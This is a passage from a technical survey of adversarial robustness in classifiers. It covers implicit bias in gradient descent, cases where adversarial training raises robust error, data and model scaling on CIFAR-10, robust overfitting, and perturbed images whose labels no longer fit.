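Both halfspaces have a standard error of 0. Gradient descent finds the first. Suppose it minimizes the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−s)), where s = y(w·x) is the score. Each example (x, y) then adds a positive multiple of yx to the weights:

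w ← w + η · yx / (1 + e^s)

where η is now the step size. For both inputs, yx equals z. If training starts at w = 0, the weights are therefore a multiple of z after every step. Stopping early makes no difference, because the direction is the same from the first step on. If training starts elsewhere, the multiple of z keeps growing, roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps, until the starting weights hardly matter.

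Scaling up either z or the weights (1, 0, ..., 0) brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so a low loss doesn't determine which of the two gradient descent finds. Gradient descent moves w along z because, among all changes to w of a given ℓ2 length, a change along z lowers the loss fastest. The 400 faint coordinates contribute four-fifths of the score, so using them lowers the loss faster, but they also account for 40/41 of the amount by which an ℓ∞ adversary can reduce the score.

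With more than two inputs, some examples affect the weights more than others. An example with a large score s changes the weights by an amount roughly proportional to e^(−s). If one example has a score of 10 and another a score of 12, the first has about seven times as much effect. When the weights have grown tenfold, the scores are 100 and 120, and the first has about 500 million times as much effect. In the long run only the examples closest to the hyperplane matter, and the direction of w approaches that of the maximum-margin halfspace in the ℓ2 norm. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, credit this result to Soudry and colleagues (2018) and several later papers. It is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of an algorithm to reach one solution among several that are equally good according to the loss. Convergence is slow, and Clarysse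 and colleagues ran logistic regression for up to ten million passes over the data in their experiments.

For standard error this preference is useful, because the maximum-margin halfspace has the guarantees described earlier. A similar guarantee holds for some networks much larger than the task requires. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues, 2017) studies two-layer networks of leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The first layer is trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example at a time. On linearly separable data, training fits every example after a number of updates that depends on the margin and the step size. Neither this number nor the bound on standard error depends on the network's width, even though a wide network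 can also fit the training set in ways that fail on new inputs.

This does not make the networks robust. When a network is trained on the two inputs z and −z, every update moves a unit's weights along z if the unit counts towards the label +1, and along −z if it counts towards −1. With small enough starting weights, the trained network therefore labels an input x by the sign of z·x, except very close to the boundary. An ℓ∞ adversary with a radius of 0.2 fools it on both training inputs, whatever the network's width.

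### Matching the optimizer to the adversary

Gradient descent prefers a large ℓ2 margin because it measures the length of a step in the ℓ2 norm. Other algorithms measure steps differently. Coordinate descent changes only the one weight to which the loss is most sensitive. Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss. Starting from w = 0, these methods reach different halfspaces on the same two inputs:

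| Method | Direction of w | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0, ..., 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient descent | (1, 0.1, ..., 0.1) | 0.12 | 2.24 | 5 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1, ..., 1) | 0.10 | 2.05 | 41 |

Each method maximises the margin in one norm, so the right choice is coordinate descent against an ℓ∞ adversary, gradient descent against an ℓ2 adversary and sign descent against an ℓ1 adversary. Faghri and colleagues also conclude that the optimizer used to train a linear model determines which kind of attack the model withstands best. AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple rules into a weighted vote, also tends to produce a large ℓ∞ margin. Clarysse and colleagues note that it converges to the classifier with the largest margin for a given sum of absolute weights.

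None of these methods requires perturbed examples. But the choice of method helps only if the designer knows the adversary's norm, and no method is best against all three adversaries.

Adversarial training can also correct the choice on these two inputs. At a training radius of t, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation reduces the push on each positive weight by t, so gradient descent increases the first weight in proportion to 1 − t and each faint weight in proportion to 0.1 − t. At t = 0.05, the weights approach the direction (0.95, 0.05, ..., 0.05), whose ℓ∞ margin is still only 0.14. From t = 0.1 upwards, the faint weights stop growing and training approaches the robust halfspace (1, 0, ..., 0). Training at half the attack radius is therefore enough in this case, and the resulting classifier withstands perturbations up to five times the attack radius.

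### When adversarial training raises the robust error

In the two-point example, the adversary does most of its damage through faint coordinates, and adversarial training removes them from the classifier. Clarysse and colleagues study the opposite case, which they call directed attacks, where the adversary targets the one coordinate that carries reliable information. The first coordinate equals s for the label +1 and −s for the label −1, and the remaining d − 1 coordinates are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, unrelated to the label. The adversary may change only the first coordinate, by at most r < s, so the halfspace w = (1, 0, ..., 0) has a robust error of 0.

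Their theorem covers training sets with fewer than d − 1 examples. Such a set is separable by the noise coordinates alone, because a hyperplane can produce any labelling of a few random points in a high-dimensional space. Let γ be the largest ℓ2 margin that the noise coordinates can achieve on the training set without the first coordinate. Adversarial training at radius t has the same effect as moving the first coordinate of every training example from s to s − t. A halfspace that puts weight a on the first coordinate and a total length of c on the noise has a margin of

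a(s − t) + cγ, with a² + c² = 1

This is largest when a and c are in the ratio of s − t to γ. As the training radius grows, the signal looks weaker during training, and the learner relies more on noise that is useless for new inputs. The robust error of the resulting halfspace at a test radius of r is exactly

Q( (s − t)(s − r) / (σγ) )

where Q(x) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds x. This error always rises with t. For every training set with fewer than d − 1 examples, adversarial training at any radius below s is worse than ordinary training, and more adversarial training is worse than less.

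In one of their experiments, Clarysse and colleagues use d = 1000, 50 training examples, s = 6, σ = 1 and a test radius of 4. The theorem puts γ between 3.1 and 5.9 with 95% probability. With a typical value of 4.4, the formula gives:

| Training radius t | Standard error | Robust error at r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.001% | 0.3% |
| 2 | below 0.001% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 32% |

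Training at the same radius as the attack, which is the usual practice, gives a robust error more than fifty times that of ordinary training.

More training examples reduce the problem, because γ is roughly σ√(d/n) for n examples, and a smaller γ means the classifier puts less weight on the noise. The difference between the two kinds of training also shrinks when there are extremely few examples, because ordinary training then fails too.

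Clarysse and colleagues explain the effect by splitting the robust error into the standard error and the chance that the adversary can change the prediction. Adversarial training lowers that chance but raises the standard error by more. This describes weaker signals well. At s = 3 and r = 2.5, with the other values unchanged, training at the radius of the attack lowers the chance of a changed prediction from 37% to 21%, but the standard error rises from 2% to 37% and the robust error from 37% to 48%. In the table above, however, the halfspace loses so much of its signal that the standard error and the chance of a changed prediction both rise, the latter from 0.3% to 18% at t = 4.

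The theorem also covers an ℓ1 adversary, who does not have to know which coordinate carries the signal. This adversary does best by changing the coordinate with the largest weight, which is the signal coordinate as long as s − t exceeds γ. An ℓ∞ adversary would change the noise coordinates too, and adversarial training would then penalize the weight on them. The result therefore depends on how the adversary matches the data, and does not apply to adversarial training on separable data in general.

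### Directed attacks on photographs

Clarysse and colleagues tested whether real images behave like this, using attacks that reduce the information about an object without changing what it is. Their main dataset, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds. One attack brightens or darkens the bird by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and leaves the background unchanged. Another blurs the bird as if it were moving. The classifiers were networks pretrained on ImageNet, so ordinary training reached a standard error below 10% even with the smallest training sets.

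With 20 training images, the robust error against the lighting attack rose as the training radius increased. The chance that the adversary could change a prediction fell slightly, but the standard error rose by more. Stopping each run at its best point on held-out images narrowed the gap between adversarial and ordinary training, but the robust error was still 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training. With more images, adversarial training gave the lower robust error. An earlier version, *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022), puts this change at about 200 images for the lighting attack. For motion blur, adversarial training increased the robust error with 20 images but reduced it with 50.

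Early stopping may also help because fitting the perturbed training set perfectly can itself harm robust generalization, according to theoretical work that Clarysse and colleagues cite, including Donhauser and colleagues (2021). The remaining difference of 4.4 points suggests that this effect explains only part of the Waterbirds result.

The same reversal occurred on CIFAR-10 when the adversary could black out any 2 × 2 square of pixels. In training, the researchers searched only the most promising positions for the square. With 500 training images, a more thorough search produced a higher robust error. This contradicts the usual advice to train against the strongest attack, but it fits the theorem, since a better search removes more of the signal.

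Another experiment is closer to the theorem because it uses a linear classifier. Clarysse and colleagues trained logistic regression on 300 infrared images of two hand gestures, with 40,000 pixels per image, against an adversary who could black out a square of the image. Robust error rose with the size of the square used in training. Pictures of the weights showed that adversarial training had moved weight from the hand to the background, much as the theorem's halfspace moves weight from the signal to the noise.

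For the usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on Waterbirds, adversarial training lowered the robust error even with few images, but raised the standard error. With ordinary training, the robust error was 100% at an ℓ∞ radius of only 2/255.

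## What image classifiers show

Experiments on images can test which of these difficulties matters in practice, because researchers can change the training set, the network or the training method and keep the other two fixed. Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and report robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the robust error. None of these changes would help if images of different classes were too close together for any classifier to be robust.

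### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues measured the class distance in four datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains some of ImageNet's classes. For each training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label in the ℓ∞ norm. They then did the same for each test image. A robust classifier can exist if the smallest of these distances is more than 2r:

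| Dataset | Usual radius r | 2r | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure of 0.094 excludes three of the 73,257 training images, which were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. The MNIST classes are far enough apart even for the radius of 0.3 that many experiments use.

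Yang and colleagues used these measurements to answer an argument by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness can be incompatible. In their example, one coordinate gives the correct label most of the time, and many other coordinates, each weakly correlated with the label, together give it almost always. The most accurate classifier relies on the weak coordinates, but the adversary can reverse them all. The example requires classes that overlap and an adversary strong enough to swap the classes' averages in the weak coordinates. Yang and colleagues found neither condition in the image datasets.

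The measurements cover only the images in each dataset, so a new image could lie closer to another class than any of these do. Such images must be rare, since test images are no closer to other classes than training images are.

The distances also don't show that a robust classifier is small or easy to learn. The class distance in CIFAR-10 is about the same as in the randomly labelled grid with five values per axis, where robust classification requires an enormous table. If photographs are easier to classify robustly than the grid, it must be because their labels have some regularity that class distance does not measure.

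The raw pixels of such datasets are also generally not linearly separable. Having 3,072 pixel values per image does not guarantee a separating hyperplane, because halfspaces on that many values have a VC dimension of 3,073 and can produce at most about 2^16,800 of the 2^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images. The theorems about linearly separable data therefore apply to photographs only by analogy, with an ordinary network in place of the accurate halfspace.

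### Training on fewer images

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether a shortage of training images could explain why their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images. They trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each larger subset contained the smaller ones, and the classes stayed balanced. For each subset and attack radius, they recorded the best accuracy any network achieved, across all the network sizes and training radii they tried.

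On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy took many more training images with an adversary than without one. The pattern was clearest on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. On that dataset, standard accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

These curves show that the networks in the experiment needed more images to become robust. They don't rule out that a better learning algorithm could get more robustness from the same images. The theorem for the Gaussian model is stronger because it covers every learning algorithm.

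The MNIST results contain an example of such a learner. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the network's first layer with a fixed one that computes two numbers for each pixel value x:

ReLU(x − t) and ReLU(x − (1 − t))

where t is a threshold, usually set to the training radius. If an adversary brightens a black pixel by up to t, both numbers stay at zero. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so this layer removes much of the perturbation before the rest of the network sees it. With this layer, the networks needed far fewer images to become robust. At a radius of 0.1, adding it gave nearly the best robust accuracy known at the time, with no other change to the network or its training.

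The original network could have learned the same filters, so the new layer added no capacity. It supplied knowledge about the images that the network would otherwise have had to learn from examples, much as rounding does in the Bernoulli model. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference.

### Robust overfitting

Yang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and found that the more robust ones had larger robust generalization gaps. Ordinary training gave no robustness and no gap. Adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 43.5% on test images and a gap of 50 points, and TRADES, at its strongest setting, gave 48.6% and a gap of 43 points.

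In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice and colleagues drew attention to robust overfitting, the rise in robust test error late in training that also appeared in the 200-epoch run by Wei and colleagues. According to Yang and colleagues, Rice's group tried several standard remedies for overfitting, but only early stopping helped, and only partly.

Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, dropout reduced the robust generalization gap from 42.7 to 26.5 percentage points. Most of this reduction came from a worse fit to the training images, where robust accuracy fell from 91.2% to 78.8%. On test images, robust accuracy rose only from 48.6% to 52.3%.

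Tian and Mao (*On Robust Overfitting*, 2023) looked for the cause of robust overfitting in the perturbations, which change as the network learns. They saved copies of a network at different stages of adversarial training and used an attack on each copy to perturb every training and test image. For each copy, they then trained a network from scratch on the perturbed training images, without further attacks, and tested it on the perturbed test images.

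On CIFAR-10, the new network's test error was 3.6% when the perturbations came from the 80th saved copy and 23.9% when they came from the 120th. Robust overfitting began over the same period. The error also rose on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and on a reduced version of ImageNet. It stayed low on MNIST, where the original network did not overfit. Tian and Mao found that the perturbations became smaller during training but pointed in more varied directions, and they argue that this makes the perturbed images harder to learn from.

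This correlation doesn't establish a cause. The attack uses the correct label to choose each perturbation, so early in training the perturbation may help reveal the label. The new network's error therefore doesn't directly measure how hard it is to classify images robustly.

Tian and Mao also list competing explanations, some of which contradict each other. In one, the cause is that the network fits the training images with the largest adversarial loss, and in another, that it fits those with the smallest. Remedies based on these explanations have reduced robust test error by only a few percentage points. If one of the proposed causes were the main one, we would expect its remedy to help more.

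### What raised the record

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen well above 47%. The highest figure on RobustBench is 73.71%, from a network with a standard accuracy of 93.68%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it on 500 million samples, most of them images from a generative model (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024).

To separate the effects of data and model size, one can compare entries in which only one of them changed. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, list networks that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020 and 2021, as well as networks from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). Their robust accuracies were:

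| Training images | ResNet-18 (11 million parameters) | WideResNet-28-10 (36 million) | WideResNet-70-16 (267 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, 2020 | – | – | 57.14% |
| With extra images, 2020 | – | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| With generated images, 2021 | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| With better generated images, 2023 | – | 67.31% | 70.69% |

Adding extra images to CIFAR-10 raised the largest network's robust accuracy by almost nine points, so the network's size cannot explain this part of the gap. The smaller WideResNet trained with the 2023 images also did better than the network seven times its size trained with the 2021 images.

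With the same kind of images, larger networks were consistently more robust. Going from 36 million to 267 million parameters raised robustness by about three points. This fits the capacity hypothesis, although larger networks may simply be easier to train.

The success of generated images is harder to explain by a simple shortage of data. The generators learned from the CIFAR-10 training images, so their output contains no information about photographs beyond those images and the generators' built-in assumptions. In the Gaussian model, no amount of computation on the same examples can overcome the lower bound. Yet robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 57% to over 70% without new photographs. The 50,000 training images must already have contained enough information for this gain, but the earlier training method failed to use it.

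Changes to the training method can also improve robust accuracy without extra images. TRADES reached 53.08% on a WideResNet-34-10 in 2019. A method that also perturbs the network's weights during training reached 56.17% on the same architecture in 2020. This three-point gain is much smaller than the gain from extra or generated images.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) seemed to improve on the record network without retraining it. The method adds a step before each activation function that replaces a feature value with the feature's average over the training set if the two are close. This removes small variations that an adversary could exploit. Robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks.

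The added step also makes the network harder to attack with gradient-based methods, because small changes to a value near the average no longer affect the output. RobustBench reports that an attack designed to get around this problem lowers the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's.

### The cost in standard accuracy

Robust networks still classify unaltered images less accurately than ordinary networks do. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinarily trained model of the same or a similar architecture. For the ℓ∞ adversary, the robust models' standard accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14 points when only identical architectures are compared, so part of it comes from imperfect matches.

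Some of this loss of accuracy seems to come from training on full-strength perturbations of images near the boundary between classes. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the training images that the network classified correctly but that an adversary could make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual perturbation radius. Reducing the training perturbations of these images to a tenth, or to zero, hardly changed the network's robustness and improved its standard accuracy. Doing the same to the other images made the network much less robust.

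Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that the harm adversarial training does to a linear classifier's performance on unperturbed inputs can grow with the training set. They measure this harm by comparing the classifier's average loss on new, unperturbed inputs with that of an ordinarily trained one, where the loss is minus the score y(w·x).

In the Gaussian model, each coordinate of an input with label y has mean yμ and noise of standard deviation σ, and the classifier's weights must lie between −1 and 1. Training multiplies each input by its label and averages the results. Ordinary training then gives each coordinate a weight of 1 or −1, depending on the sign of its average. Adversarial training at radius r does the same for coordinates whose average is larger than r in absolute value, but gives the rest a weight of zero.

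Suppose μ = 1, σ = 2 and r = 0.5. After one example, the averages are mostly noise and both classifiers are poor, so the difference in loss is only about 0.01 per coordinate. After 16 examples, ordinary training gets the sign of almost every coordinate right, while adversarial training still discards many coordinates whose averages are below 0.5. Both classifiers have improved, but the difference has grown to about 0.11. After 64 examples, nearly all the averages are above 0.5 and the difference has fallen to about 0.02.

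If r is larger than μ, the difference keeps growing. More examples bring the averages closer to μ, which is below r, so adversarial training discards more of the coordinates and the robust classifier gets worse on unperturbed inputs. When r is just below μ, the difference eventually shrinks, but the number of examples this takes grows without limit as r approaches μ.

Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for the Bernoulli model and observe the same pattern in a simple regression problem. They measure the loss on unperturbed inputs, so their results do not show that more data makes classifiers less robust. This loss also keeps falling as the scores of correctly classified inputs grow, so the difference in loss can grow even if the difference in standard error does not.

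On CIFAR-10, additional training images have narrowed the gap in standard accuracy between robustly trained and ordinary networks. The robustly trained WideResNet-70-16 had a standard accuracy of 85.29% with CIFAR-10 alone, 91.10% with the extra images used in 2020 and 93.25% with the generated images used in 2023. Bunzel gives 95.34% as the reference value for an ordinary network of this kind. Chen and colleagues' model behaves the same way when the adversary is weaker than the signal and the training set is large.

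### Scaling curves and their ceilings

Several groups have fitted curves to show how robustness grows with scale. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that the success rate of attacks falls with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size lowers the rate by about the same amount. It finds no ceiling on this improvement. However, its attacks include random perturbations and geometric masks laid over the image, so the results may not carry over to an ℓ∞ adversary who searches for the worst perturbation.

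For the ℓ∞ adversary on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from generators of different quality. With N parameters and D images of a given quality, they modelled the loss on perturbed test images as

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where A, B, E, α and β are fitted numbers. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E remains. Better images lower E. Even for a hypothetical generator whose images match the real ones perfectly, the fitted E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

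The fitted curves also show that, with high-quality images, the number of parameters and the number of images should grow at about the same rate as the computing budget increases. The record network of 2023 had too many parameters for the amount of data it used. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network on more data, reducing the parameters from 267 million to 79 million and raising robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%.

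Further gains would take much more computation. Training the current record network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. The estimate assumes unlimited training data and current methods, so a more efficient method could change it considerably.

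The ceiling of 90% is much less certain than the advice on how to use a compute budget, and the experiments do not settle whether a ceiling exists. The estimate depends on extending the curve far beyond the largest experiments and on including E, a floor on the loss, in the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler curve without E, which predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations for one of the generators. For the same generator, the two formulas with E put the floor at 0.55 and 0.56, so under them the loss could never fall to 0.50.

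The results also can't confirm that robust classifiers must grow exponentially with the dimension. Every network in the study classifies the same kind of image, so the dimension never changes. The slow gains show that robustness on CIFAR-10 requires large networks, but they would look the same if the required size grew polynomially with a large constant. A direct test would need datasets with different intrinsic dimensions but the same distance between classes. Pope and colleagues varied the intrinsic dimension of generated images to study standard learning, and one could repeat their experiment with adversarial training.

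### When the label no longer fits

A ceiling could also come from the benchmark, which counts the original label as correct even if the perturbed image no longer looks like that class. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, classified the perturbed versions, and the three people then classified the originals.

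On average, the people labelled about 64% of the perturbed images correctly. If they had also labelled all 7,371 remaining images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the fitted curve. The match is suggestive, but the people were three members of the research team, a small and unrepresentative sample. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original images, so some of their errors were on images that were hard to recognize even before the attack.

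The researchers called a perturbed image valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most participants saw the same wrong class as the network. In the rest, they saw no clear object. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

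Invalid images, whose labels no longer fit, account for little more than a quarter of the network's robust errors. People could still recognize most of the images that fooled it. Invalid images may therefore help explain a ceiling near 90%, but they do not explain why the best network is still far below that ceiling.

These findings are consistent with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, because a picture can look like a deer without being close, pixel by pixel, to any photograph of a deer in the dataset. No two CIFAR-10 images with different labels are closer than 0.212, yet a change of only 0.031 can make a horse look like a deer. A classifier that picks the nearest class would still label the changed image "horse", which is the correct answer under the benchmark. A robust accuracy of 100% on these test images is therefore mathematically possible, but a classifier that achieved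 it would have to label some of the perturbed images differently than people would.

The same problem can arise during training. Adversarial training keeps the original label for every perturbed image, so if the perturbation changes what the image shows, the network learns from a wrong label. Some researchers cited by Tian and Mao consider these wrong labels a cause of robust overfitting. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks used in training produce invalid images. More images or a larger network would not correct the labels, but a smaller training radius for the affected images might.
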